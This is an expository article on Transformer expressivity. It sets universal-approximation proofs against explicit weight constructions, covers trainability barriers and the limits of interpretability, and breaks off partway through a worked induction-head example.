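# Explicit weight constructions and universal approximation for Transformers: what each explains about trained models

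## Representing, approximating and learning a function

A Transformer is a neural network that turns each symbol in a sequence into a list of numbers, then revises those lists over a series of layers, using information from other positions in the sequence. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the architecture in 2017, and nearly all large language models now use it. A Transformer's behaviour depends on its weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the error on a set of examples.

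Two bodies of theory describe what a Transformer can compute. Universal-approximation theorems show that, for any continuous function on a bounded domain and any desired accuracy, some Transformer approximates the function that closely. Explicit constructions give weights that carry out a particular algorithm, such as counting or copying. Neither kind of result is about training. Researchers still use both to explain what trained models do, and whether this is justified depends on exactly what each theorem states.

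### One Transformer layer

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the Transformer architecture in a form suited to proofs. The input is a string of $n$ tokens, which in practice are words or pieces of words. Each token and each position has a vector of $d$ numbers. At position $i$, the layer receives $x_i$, the sum of the token's vector and the position's vector.

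An attention head multiplies every $x_i$ by three matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ determine a score. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values, passed through one more matrix:

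$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Models that generate text also apply a mask, which sets $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ whenever $j$ comes after $i$, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

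The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to $x_i$, which gives the residual sum $y_i$. A small feed-forward network (the MLP) then computes $W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 y_i + b_1) + b_2$ at each position separately, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the layer adds the result to $y_i$. So attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Practical models also rescale the vectors between steps. Some proofs omit this rescaling for simplicity, although Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that it can drastically change what the architecture can express.

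We take the three-token input 1 0 1 and let $x_i$ be the vector (bit, 1, 0), with no position vector. We choose $W_Q$ to read off the second coordinate, so every query is 1. We choose $W_K$ to multiply the bit by log 2 and $W_V$ to read off the bit. With $d_{\text{key}} = 1$, the head at position 3 computes the following.

| Position | Token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
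| 1 | 1 | log 2 | 2 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | log 2 | 2 | 2/5 | 1 |

The weighted average is 0.8. If $W_O$ maps it to the spare third coordinate, the residual sum at position 3 is (1, 1, 0.8), which the MLP can then process.

Changing one number in this head gives the other kinds of attention that theorists study. Replacing log 2 with 0 gives all three positions weight 1/3. This is uniform attention, and the output, 2/3, is the fraction of 1s in the string. An MLP that compares this fraction with 1/2 solves MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether more than half the bits are 1. Replacing log 2 with a very large number puts nearly all the weight on the two 1s. In the limit, this becomes hard attention, which selects only the highest-scoring positions. Some versions split the weight among tied positions, as here, and others give it all to one of them.

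### Three kinds of claim

A Transformer with weights $\theta$ computes a function $T_\theta$. An approximation theorem establishes that for every target function $f$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is some $\theta$ for which $T_\theta$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$. The weights are chosen after $f$ and $\varepsilon$, so they may depend on both, and a tighter tolerance may require a larger network.

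A construction theorem gives explicit weights $\theta$ for which a Transformer implements one algorithm $A$, so that $T_\theta(x) = A(x)$ for every permitted input $x$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects techniques for encoding algorithms in this way, from arithmetic in the MLP to routing data through attention.

A learning theorem must also specify how the starting weights are chosen, how the model is trained and where the data comes from. Under those conditions, it guarantees that the weights at the end of training compute $f$, or do so with high probability.

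Approximation and construction theorems both concern expressivity, meaning which functions an architecture can compute for some setting of its weights. The learning theorem concerns learnability. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability. They are right, since training cannot find weights that do not exist, but expressivity does not guarantee trainability. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes approximation theory as an account of what a network can represent before training is considered. Liu, Makkuva and Lee, in *Sandbox for the Blackbox*, add that such results leave open whether and how training finds a solution.

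### Weights that training does not reach

The simplest counterexample needs only the attention formula. If training starts with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both at zero, every score is zero and the head averages. The scores depend on the product of the two matrices, so the gradient for $W_Q$ has a factor of $W_K$ and vice versa, as the equations in *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) show for a one-layer Transformer. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the head will keep averaging however long training runs and whatever the data. Weights for a selective head exist (log 2 was enough in the table), but this run never reaches them.

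Training usually starts from small random weights rather than exactly zero. Chen and colleagues show that, in their setting, the attention matrices then stay near zero for an initial phase before growing exponentially. *Local to Global* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more worrying example, small enough to work through by hand, where the usual start also fails.

The data are strings of bits in which each bit depends only on the one before. After a 0, the next bit is 1 with probability $p = 0.5$. After a 1, the next bit is 0 with probability $q = 0.8$, and so 1 with probability 0.2. The network has one layer and weight tying, a common economy in which the vector that represents a token on the way in also serves to produce the output. Makkuva and colleagues observed that on such data the trained weight matrices take a very simple form. If the network starts in that form, and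 attention (which contributes almost nothing on these data) drops out, two numbers and a bias $b$ describe everything: $e$ for the embedding and $w$ for the MLP. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$, with

$$z = e^2\,(1 + 2w|w|)\,x_n + b - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

where $x_n$ is the current bit.

Weights that solve this task are easy to write down. The correct predictions are 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and $\sigma(-\log 4) = 0.2$, $z$ must be 0 after a 0 and $-\log 4$ after a 1. One explicit construction is $w = -1$, which makes the bracket equal to $-1$, with $e^2 = \log 4$ and $b = \log 2$. The "for every target" claim also holds for this small model. For every $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, some choice of weights gives exactly the right probabilities, because $1 + 2w|w|$ can take any real value.

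When training starts from small random weights, $e$ and $w$ are near zero, so the bracket is close to 1 and the coefficient of $x_n$ is slightly positive. The network therefore gives a 1 slightly better odds after a 1 than after a 0, while in the data a 1 is more likely after a 0. Gradient descent could correct this by pushing $w$ below $-1/\sqrt{2}$, about $-0.71$, which would make the bracket negative, or it could shrink $e$. The gradient for $w$ is proportional to $e^2|w|$, which is tiny near the origin, while the gradient for $e$ is proportional to $e$. So $e$ shrinks, which makes the gradient for $w$ even smaller. At $e = 0$ the output no longer depends on the current bit, and the network always predicts a 1 with probability $p/(p+q)$, about 0.38.

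Makkuva and colleagues proved that whenever $p + q > 1$, gradient flow (the continuous-time version of gradient descent) started from small random values converges to such a local minimum with high probability. For these values of $p$ and $q$, the loss there is about 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the hand-written solution. When they trained the full one-layer model, rather than the two-parameter version, on the same data from a standard initialization, it also ended with the same loss as a predictor that ignores the current bit. The full model reached the optimum when they initialized every embedding coordinate to 0.5 and filled the two MLP matrices with 1s and −1s.

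Training also succeeds from the usual small initialization if $p + q < 1$. Untying the weights helps too. In *Attention with Markov* (2024), an earlier paper by largely the same group, the untied model learns the correct probabilities while the tied one gets stuck. The architecture can express the solution in all these cases, so expressivity cannot explain why training succeeds in some and fails in others.

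The gap seen with two-state chains also appears with PARITY, the task of saying whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. Transformers can represent solutions to this task. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, wrote programs for it and compiled them into Transformer weights. But when Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small Transformers on PARITY, the networks could not fit even their training data. They take this as a sign of an optimisation barrier, since a network that only generalised badly would still fit the training data.

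### One length and every length

"For every length $n$ there are weights that work" is a weaker claim than "there are weights that work for every length $n$". Approximation theorems usually make the weaker one, because they treat the input as a fixed number of vectors. Theorists who compare Transformers with automata want the stronger one. Kolaitis and Sengupta accordingly do not count length among a Transformer's parameters: one network should handle strings of any length, as a finite automaton does. Strobl and colleagues point out what goes wrong otherwise. With a maximum length, every set of strings that a network might have to recognise is finite, and distinctions between easy and hard sets collapse. (A large enough lookup table recognises any finite set.)

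The uniform head for MAJORITY passes the stronger test, at least in exact arithmetic. It outputs the fraction of 1s for inputs of any length, and the threshold stays at 1/2.

A head that has to select one token does worse on long inputs. Suppose it must pick out the only 1 in a string of 0s, and its score is log 100 at the 1 and 0 everywhere else. The 1 then gets attention weight $100/(99+n)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. The weight is 0.98 for three tokens, 0.50 for 101 and 0.09 for a thousand. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that if the gap between the highest and lowest score is at most $\delta$, no attention weight can exceed $\exp(\delta)/n$. They also trained a small model to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharp at those sizes and spread out towards uniform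 as they added more items.

How tightly this bound limits attention in a real model depends on the gap. On a file of about 4,000 tokens of code, Veličković and colleagues measured an average gap of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. Since exp(5.69) is about 296, a head with that gap can put at most about 7% of its attention on any one token when it attends over the whole file. The widest gap they found in the model was 14.78, which is large enough that the bound imposes no limit at this length.

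Some constructions get round the theorem by using position vectors that grow without limit, such as the index $i$ itself. The theorem's version for whole Transformers excludes these because it assumes that the input vectors come from a finite set. Other constructions let the weights depend on $n$. Strobl and colleagues regard this as a substantial concession, because learning such a solution from data would mean learning a different Transformer for each maximum length. Liu and colleagues make a similar concession in their PARITY solution. Attention averages the bits, and an MLP multiplies the average by the length and takes the remainder on division by 2, but the network gets wider as the strings get longer. The programs that Shaw and colleagues compiled for the same task use an algorithm that does not change with length.

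### Same outputs, different steps

Two networks can give the same output on every input and still compute it differently. For example, exclusive-or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. One method checks whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are 1, and returns true if only the first check is true. Another checks whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second bit is 1, and returns true if either check is true. When both bits are 1, both checks are true in the first method and false in the second. Interventions also have different effects. On that same input, forcing the "both are 1" check to false changes the first method's output from false to true.

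Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm inside a trained network, including its intermediate steps. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), a full explanation contains an algorithm and a map from the network's internal activations to the algorithm's variables. The map must be consistent, meaning that running the network for a step and then reading off a variable gives the same result as reading off the variables first and then running the algorithm for a step.

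More than one explanation of a trained network can pass the accepted tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny MLP, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR. They tested two candidate formulas by overwriting internal activations and checking whether the output changed as each formula predicted. Both passed perfectly, at many different locations in the network. They also started from subnetworks instead of formulas, and found 85 that each compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each subnetwork could be read as a set of logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways. They call the missing property identifiability, which would require the tests to single out one explanation.

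These are toy networks without attention, and the number of explanations fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once. A language model must use its weights for far more tasks, so perhaps the ambiguity shrinks further. But size alone did not remove the ambiguity. A larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid subnetworks in just its last few layers.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) studies networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return a colour, so a single picture shows a network's behaviour on all its inputs. One network trained by ordinary gradient descent draws a symmetrical skull that matches the target, but it has no single internal representation of that symmetry. Perturbing its weights shows that the two halves of the face depend on separate, tangled pathways.

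An approximation theorem describes only outputs, so it does not bear on how a trained model computes them. A construction specifies the internal steps, so it can serve as a hypothesis about a trained model. Researchers have not settled what would confirm such a hypothesis. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and propose testing whether two models share an interpretation without first specifying it. High accuracy on MAJORITY would show that a trained network gets the answers right, but not that it uses the averaging head. Testing that requires finding a head that averages, altering its output, and checking whether the network's answer changes at the point where the fraction crosses one half.

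## Universal-approximation proofs for Transformers

Universal approximation is older than the Transformer. Around 1990 George Cybenko and Kurt Hornik separately proved it for networks with one hidden layer, which compute $\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\,\sigma(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$, where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as a sigmoid. The number of hidden units, $N$, can be as large as necessary. With a single input it is easy to picture why this works. A very steep sigmoid is nearly a step, the difference between two steps is a bump over a short interval, and a row of bumps with the right heights traces the curve. (Cybenko's own proof was by contradiction and gave no recipe for the weights.)

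Transformers need a separate proof because their feed-forward layers apply the same weights at every position and attention compares tokens only in pairs. It is therefore not obvious that the output can depend on a whole sequence in an arbitrary way. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that it can in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* (2019).

### What Yun and colleagues proved

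The input is a matrix $X$ with $n$ columns, one for each token, and $d$ numbers in each column. The output has the same shape. Each Transformer block is tiny, with two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden units in the feed-forward layer, but the number of blocks has no limit. The blocks have no mask and no rescaling step. The distance between a target $f$ and a network $g$ is

$$d_p(f,g) = \left(\int \lVert f(X) - g(X) \rVert_p^p \, dX\right)^{1/p}, \qquad 1 \le p < \infty$$

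This is an average over the domain, so a network can be close to $f$ in this sense and still be badly wrong on a small region.

Theorem 2 covers continuous functions that are zero outside a bounded region and are permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. For every such $f$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some stack of these blocks computes a function $g$ with $d_p(f,g) \le \varepsilon$. Theorem 3 shows that if the network can also add a trainable position vector to each token, the same conclusion holds for every continuous function on a closed, bounded domain, whether or not it is permutation equivariant.

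Position vectors are necessary for the second theorem because a block without them is permutation equivariant. Its attention scores depend on the tokens but not on their positions, so for any choice of weights, the word "dog" gets the same output vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The proof of Theorem 3 adds 0 to every coordinate of the first token, 1 to every coordinate of the second and so on, which puts each position in its own range of values.

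### Rounding, coding and looking up

The first step replaces $f$ with a step function. We cut the domain, which we can take to be $[0,1]^{d \times n}$, into cubes of width $\delta$. Because $f$ is continuous, it changes so little within a small enough cube that one constant per cube approximates it to within $\varepsilon/3$. The network then has to identify the input's cube and output that cube's constant.

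Feed-forward layers do the rounding. Each one lowers the entries between $k\delta$ and $(k+1)\delta$ to $k\delta$, for one value of $k$. About $d/\delta$ such layers round the whole input to a corner of its cube. The attention layers in between add nothing to the residual connection, so the input passes through them unchanged.

Attention does the next step, the core of the proof. Yun and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentences "I am happy" and "I am Bob". The word "I" enters the network as the same vector in both. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so unless attention first makes the two vectors differ, the network must give "I" the same output in both sentences. They therefore require a contextual mapping, which assigns each token a number that no other token has, in the same input or any other, so that the number identifies both the token and everything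 around it. (Without position vectors, reorderings of an input count as the same input.)

The proof uses hard attention because averaging would not distinguish the tokens 0.1 and 0.4 from 0.2 and 0.3, since both pairs average 0.25. With $d = 1$, let the keys and values be the tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$ themselves, and let the query at position $j$ be $z_j - b$. If $z_j$ is above the threshold $b$, the largest token gets the highest score. If $z_j$ is below $b$, the query is negative and reverses the order, so the smallest token gets the highest score. The layer subtracts from this head a second head with a slightly higher threshold $b'$. The two heads cancel unless $z_j$ lies between $b$ and $b'$, in which case the difference is the largest token minus the smallest. The layer multiplies this difference by $1/\delta$ and adds it to $z_j$.

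One layer can thus shift the tokens that have one particular value and leave the others unchanged. A series of $1/\delta$ layers does this for the values $0, \delta, 2\delta, \dots$ in increasing order, and a final layer adds a large multiple of the largest token to every position. With $\delta = 0.1$ and the made-up values I = 0.1, am = 0.2, Bob = 0.4 and happy = 0.5, the two sentences change as follows.

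| Stage | "I am happy" | "I am Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded input | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 |
| After shifting "I" | 4.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 3.1, 0.2, 0.4 |
| After shifting "am" | 4.1, 39.2, 0.5 | 3.1, 29.2, 0.4 |
| After shifting the last word | 4.1, 39.2, 387.5 | 3.1, 29.2, 288.4 |
| After adding 10,000 times the largest | 3,875,004.1; 3,875,039.2; 3,875,387.5 | 2,884,003.1; 2,884,029.2; 2,884,288.4 |

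The first shift multiplies the spread of the tokens in "I am happy", 0.4, by 10 and adds the result to 0.1. Each later shift includes the result of the one before, so the last number depends on all three words. Yun and colleagues prove that this last number is different for every set of distinct tokens. When each token has $d$ numbers, the proof first packs them into one number, and the series of shifts takes $(1/\delta)^d$ layers.

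The network then looks up the output for each code, using one feed-forward layer per code. If a token's code is within $\delta/2$ of 3,875,004.1, the layer for that number replaces the token's vector with the output that $f$ requires for "I" in "I am happy". The layer leaves every other token unchanged.

So far the network uses hard attention and activation functions with jumps. To turn it into an ordinary Transformer, the proof multiplies the attention scores by a large constant, which brings softmax as close to hard attention as desired. It also replaces each jump with a steep ramp made from ReLUs, which is why the blocks need four hidden units.

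The coding step fails if an input contains the same token twice, because the two copies always shift together. The network in Theorem 2 outputs zero for such inputs. When tokens are arbitrary real vectors, the share of the domain these inputs fill goes to zero as $\delta$ shrinks, so they add little to the average error. In text, however, repeated words are common. Theorem 3 avoids this problem because position vectors make any two tokens different.

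### The size of the table

Almost all the layers are in the lookup step. Each block has on the order of $d$ parameters, and the total for Theorem 2 is

$$O\!\left(\frac{d\,n\,(1/\delta)^{dn}}{n!}\right)$$

The count is divided by $n!$ because all reorderings of an input share one set of entries. For a very small problem with ten tokens of four numbers each and cubes of width 0.1, the count, ignoring the constant, is $40 \times 10^{40} / 3{,}628{,}800$, or about $10^{35}$ parameters. A trillion is only $10^{12}$. Halving $\delta$ multiplies the count by $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, raising it to about $10^{47}$. Adding an eleventh token at the original width multiplies it by 1,000. Theorem 3 has no $n!$ because order matters there, so the original problem needs about $4 \times 10^{41}$ parameters. Yun and colleagues also show that, for continuous functions in general, no other way of storing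 the values on the cubes would avoid this exponential growth.

This proof specifies its weights layer by layer, as explicitly as the construction of the averaging head for MAJORITY. But the averaging head has a handful of weights, which stay the same for strings of any length. A lookup network for MAJORITY on ten-bit strings would store answers for 1,024 strings, and eleven-bit strings would need another network with twice as many answers. Nothing in the lookup network's weights would reflect that the task is about counting. A network for an unrelated function of ten bits would use the same rounding, coding and lookup, with different answers in the table.

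### What later proofs save, and what they assume

The depth of the coding step is an obvious target for improvement, since it takes 10,001 attention layers when $d = 4$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, attribute this depth to hard attention. They prove that one layer of hard attention cannot be a contextual mapping, however many heads it has, but that a single softmax head can, even if its query, key and value matrices all have rank 1.

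Softmax succeeds because it gives every token some weight. In the simplest case the head's values are the same numbers as its scores, $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and it returns

$$\text{boltz}(a) = \frac{\sum_i a_i \exp(a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

Hard attention returns 10 for both (0, 10) and (5, 10), so it cannot distinguish them. The softmax head returns 9.9995 for the first and 9.967 for the second. For scores far enough apart and at most $r$ in size, Kajitsuka and Sato prove that the results for different inputs differ by at least $(\log n)^2 \exp(-2r)$. With two tokens and scores up to 10, this is about one billionth. The single layer replaces thousands of layers, but later layers may have to distinguish numbers extremely close together.

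The theorem also assumes that different tokens are separated by some minimum distance and that no token occurs twice in an input, although adding position vectors removes the second condition. The proof gets universal approximation by adding one feed-forward layer before attention, to round the input, and one after it, to look up the output, so it still relies on a table. In this construction, a one-layer Transformer that memorises $N$ sequences uses $4(s+d) + d(2nN + d)$ weights, where $s$ is the head size. For universal approximation, $N$ grows with the number of cubes.

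Kajitsuka and Sato tested the rank-1 design by training it to label names in news text. With one layer, training accuracy was still rising after 400 passes through the data and reached 98.7% after 800. Versions with three and six layers reached that accuracy much faster. Kajitsuka and Sato conjecture that extra layers mainly speed up learning.

Other proofs assume that the target is smooth. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) assumes that $|f(X) - f(Y)|$ is at most a constant times $\lVert X - Y \rVert^\gamma$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This condition determines how small the cubes must be, whereas continuity alone guarantees only that some width is small enough. Two layers then suffice, with a total number of parameters proportional to $\varepsilon^{-dn/\gamma}$. For the ten-token problem with $\gamma =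 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is still $10^{40}$. The paper also bounds the error at every point and not just on average, but that version needs $3^{dn}$ attention heads, or about $10^{19}$ here.

Attention in this proof only averages, but an average can identify a sequence if an earlier layer has recoded the tokens. This recoding is why the proof doesn't contradict the earlier example of 0.1 and 0.4. Suppose the first token contributes only to the first decimal place, the second token only to the second, and so on. The digits of the sum then give the whole sequence, and the average is the sum divided by a known number.

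More smoothness eventually reduces the exponent. *Transformer Approximations from ReLUs* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) considers functions of $D$ input numbers with $r$ bounded derivatives. The width needed to approximate them is $\varepsilon^{-D/r}$, up to logarithms and constants. With 40 input numbers and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is $10^{40}$ for one derivative, 10,000 for ten and 10 for forty. The width therefore avoids exponential growth in $D$ only for targets that are about as many times differentiable as they have inputs. The construction also multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$, so it saves weights partly by making the softmax sharper.

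A third group of proofs removes the feed-forward layers. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes attention act as an activation function. To compute $w \cdot x + t$, clipped to the range from $a$ to $b$, it places $p$ evenly spaced anchors in that range. The attention score is highest for the anchor nearest to $w \cdot x + t$, and the head returns that anchor. With ten anchors from 0 to 0.9, a value of 0.33 gives 0.3. The error is at most $(b-a)/p$, plus the error from any weight the softmax gives to the wrong anchors. A clipped linear function is a ReLU with a ceiling, so sums of them can approximate any continuous function, and two attention layers are enough to do this.

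In *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove universal approximation with one layer and one head. They assign each region of the domain a linear function that is larger there than the functions assigned to the other regions. Softmax picks out the largest function, and the head returns the output stored for its region. This lookup table is stored in the attention values instead of the feed-forward layers.

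Before attention, both 2025 proofs apply a linear map that mixes positions and creates extra columns to hold the anchors or regions. A standard Transformer has no such component. Hu and colleagues make this point about the two-layer result in their 2026 paper, and their own construction needs only a padding token and ordinary attention layers.

### What the theorem explains

Yun and colleagues showed that a network with shared weights and pairwise comparisons can represent any continuous function of a sequence. So if a Transformer fails at a task with inputs of a fixed length, some Transformer, possibly a much larger one, could still do it. The theorem doesn't establish whether a network of a given size has weights that would work, and a trillion-parameter model is far below the $10^{35}$ of the worked example.

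In *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) survey seven Transformer variants, including sparse and low-rank attention, and list all seven as universal. But they also report a result by Luo and colleagues that Transformers cannot approximate some continuous functions if they encode only the relative distance between tokens, and only inside the attention scores. If all the input tokens are identical, every weighted average of them is the same, so the network gives the same output at every position, even when the target function requires different outputs.

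Yun and colleagues also conclude that attention works out the context and feed-forward layers turn it into the output. Part of this follows from the architecture, since only attention moves information between positions, but the rest is specific to their proof. In the construction by Jiao and colleagues, attention takes an average and the feed-forward layers do everything else, while Hu and colleagues use no feed-forward layers. These networks can approximate the same functions, so we cannot infer from the theorem how a trained model divides the work between attention and feed-forward layers.

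The evidence from trained models is mixed. Yun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained Transformer gave the same word different vectors in different sentences, as a contextual mapping would. But those vectors also clustered by meaning, which the proof gives no reason to expect. Yun and colleagues also doubt that a model of fixed depth can compute an exact contextual mapping.

Their own experiments also suggest that most of a trained model's accuracy does not depend on an exact contextual mapping. They replaced attention in BERT, a 12-layer language model, with simpler operations that do not compute a contextual mapping, and trained each version to fill in missing words. Standard attention reached 63% accuracy, a version based on convolutions reached 60%, and plain averaging reached only 28%. Replacing just the first one or two attention layers with convolutions improved performance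 on later tasks.

### A result that is true of every behaviour

Suppose a language model reads a short story and correctly names the character who left the room. Theorem 3 implies that, for stories of that length, some Transformer gives the right answer. It also implies that another Transformer always names the wrong character, and that a third is right except when the story mentions a cat. The theorem holds whichever of these we observe, so it cannot explain why we observed the first.

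The theorem also does not explain how trained models generalise. Two functions can agree on every sum in a training set even if one adds correctly everywhere and the other returns zero for any sum outside the set. Transformers can approximate both with the same error on the training data. Which one a model learns depends on the training procedure, which the theorem does not address. At a fixed input length, the theorem covers both MAJORITY and PARITY, although small Transformers failed to learn PARITY.

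The proof describes internal steps, so it does make a testable prediction, but the prediction is the same for every target function. If every trained model rounded its input, computed a unique code and looked up the answer in a table, we could find these steps and still not know whether the model adds, translates or plays chess, because that information would all be in the table.

In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) prove that one Transformer with fixed internal weights can exactly reproduce any Transformer with $H$ heads, $L$ layers, internal dimension $d$ and no feed-forward layers. This holds at every input length, provided the fixed Transformer's embedding is wide enough. Only its input embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, depends on the target Transformer, whereas universal approximation lets the internal weights change with the target.

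The construction stores the target's weights in the embedding. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, information can take $H^L$ routes through the network, and the embedding sets aside a block of coordinates for each route. The fixed weights only have to select the right block at each layer, so they can all be 0s and 1s. Random weights also work, with probability 1. The construction's width grows like $H^L$, and Liu and colleagues prove that any method that copies the target's attention patterns needs a width of at least $H^{L/2}$, which is about three million for 12 heads and 12 layers. Two such networks can have the same internal weights even if one balances brackets and the other does an unrelated task, so a description of those weights alone would not reveal what either network does.

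Training does not always find the right embedding. In one experiment, the network had to find the previous occurrence of the current token and read off what followed it (an induction head), repeating this up to four times. Liu and colleagues trained only the embedding and output matrix of a network with hand-written internal weights, and it scored between 30% and 39%, where guessing gives 20%. They attribute the low scores to optimisation, not a lack of capacity. Adding residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors at each step, raised the score to 100% on every version of the task. However, their exact theorem does not extend to standard layer normalisation, one of the two additions that made training work.

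The 2026 paper by Hu and colleagues points out that universality bounds give the network size needed to approximate a whole class of functions, and a particular function in the class may need a far smaller network. In their constructions, taking the larger of two numbers needs a fixed number of heads and layers, whatever the accuracy. Multiplying all the input numbers together needs a fixed width and a depth that grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The table-based proof would treat both of these like any other continuous function, so showing that smaller networks suffice required working out how to compute them.

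## Writing an algorithm into the weights

An explicit construction, unlike a lookup network, implements an algorithm for one task. The two constructions below illustrate the main uses of attention in such proofs, which are averaging over many positions (for MAJORITY) and fetching information from a single position (for copying).

### MAJORITY with one averaging head

*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) proves that one layer with one head can solve MAJORITY. The construction sets $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to zero, so the head averages the value vectors.

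Let $x_i$ be the vector (bit, 1, 0) again. $W_V$ extracts the bit, $W_O$ writes the average into the third coordinate, and the MLP does nothing. The readout takes the dot product of the vector with (0, −1/2, 1), which gives the fraction of 1s minus one half, and the network outputs yes if the result is positive. Merrill and colleagues compare the fraction of 1s with the fraction of 0s, which is the same test. Apart from the embedding, this network has four nonzero weights.

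On the string 1 0 1 1 0, each bit gets weight 1/5 and the head returns 3/5. The vector at the last position changes from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0.6). The readout is 0.1, so the answer is yes. If the fourth bit is 0 instead, the average falls to 2/5, the readout is −0.1 and the answer is no.

A later layer may need a clean 0 or 1 instead of a positive or negative number. An MLP can compute $(\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(z-\varepsilon))/\varepsilon$, which is 0 when $z \le 0$ and 1 when $z \ge \varepsilon$. But a majority of one vote gives $z = 1/(2n)$, which is 0.1 for five bits and about 0.0005 for 1,001 bits, so any fixed $\varepsilon$ is too large for long enough strings. Merrill and colleagues avoid this by applying layer normalisation to a pair of numbers, where the first is the difference between the two fractions and the second is 0. Layer normalisation subtracts the pair's mean and divides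 by its standard deviation, so (0.2, 0) and (0.001, 0) both become (1, −1). This works exactly only if the normalisation omits the small constant that practical models add to avoid dividing by zero.

### Copying with two heads in sequence

A network with an induction head should output B after reading A B C A, because B followed the earlier A.

The construction needs two layers because the vector for B initially contains nothing about the A before it, so the last A has nothing to match until another head moves that information. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Sanford and colleagues that a one-layer Transformer cannot do this task if its size grows more slowly than the sequence length.

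The construction here follows the recipe in the *Cookbook*, with one addition from Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*: a start marker at the front of the string, which serves as the default position when there is no match. The vector at position $i$ is $(c_i, p_i, o_i, i, i^2, 1)$. The block $c_i$ has a 1 in the slot for the current token and 0 in the others. The blocks $p_i$ and $o_i$ have the same format and start out empty, ready for the previous token and the output. With three letters and the start marker, this takes 15 numbers. The attention scores of the two heads are

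$$s^{(1)}_{ij} = \beta\left(2(i-1)j - j^2\right), \qquad s^{(2)}_{ij} = \beta\left(c_i \cdot p_j + \tfrac{1}{2} b_j\right)$$

where $b_j$ is 1 at the start marker and 0 elsewhere, and $\beta$ is a large constant that makes the softmax sharp. Both heads use a causal mask, and the MLPs do nothing.

The first head fetches the previous token. Its score equals $\beta\left((i-1)^2 - (j-(i-1))^2\right)$, which is highest at $j = i-1$. From position 5, for instance, the scores for positions 1 to 5 are 7, 12, 15, 16 and 15, times $\beta$. The head copies $c_j$ from the winning position into $p_i$, so every position now stores the identity of the token before it. (The start marker has no predecessor and stores itself.)

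The second head uses the current token as its query and the stored previous tokens as its keys. The dot product $c_i \cdot p_j$ is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The head then copies the token at the matching position into $o_i$.

| Position | Token | Previous token, stored by head 1 | Head 2 score from position 5, divided by $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | start | 1/2 |
| 2 | A | start | 0 |
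| 3 | B | A | 1 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 |

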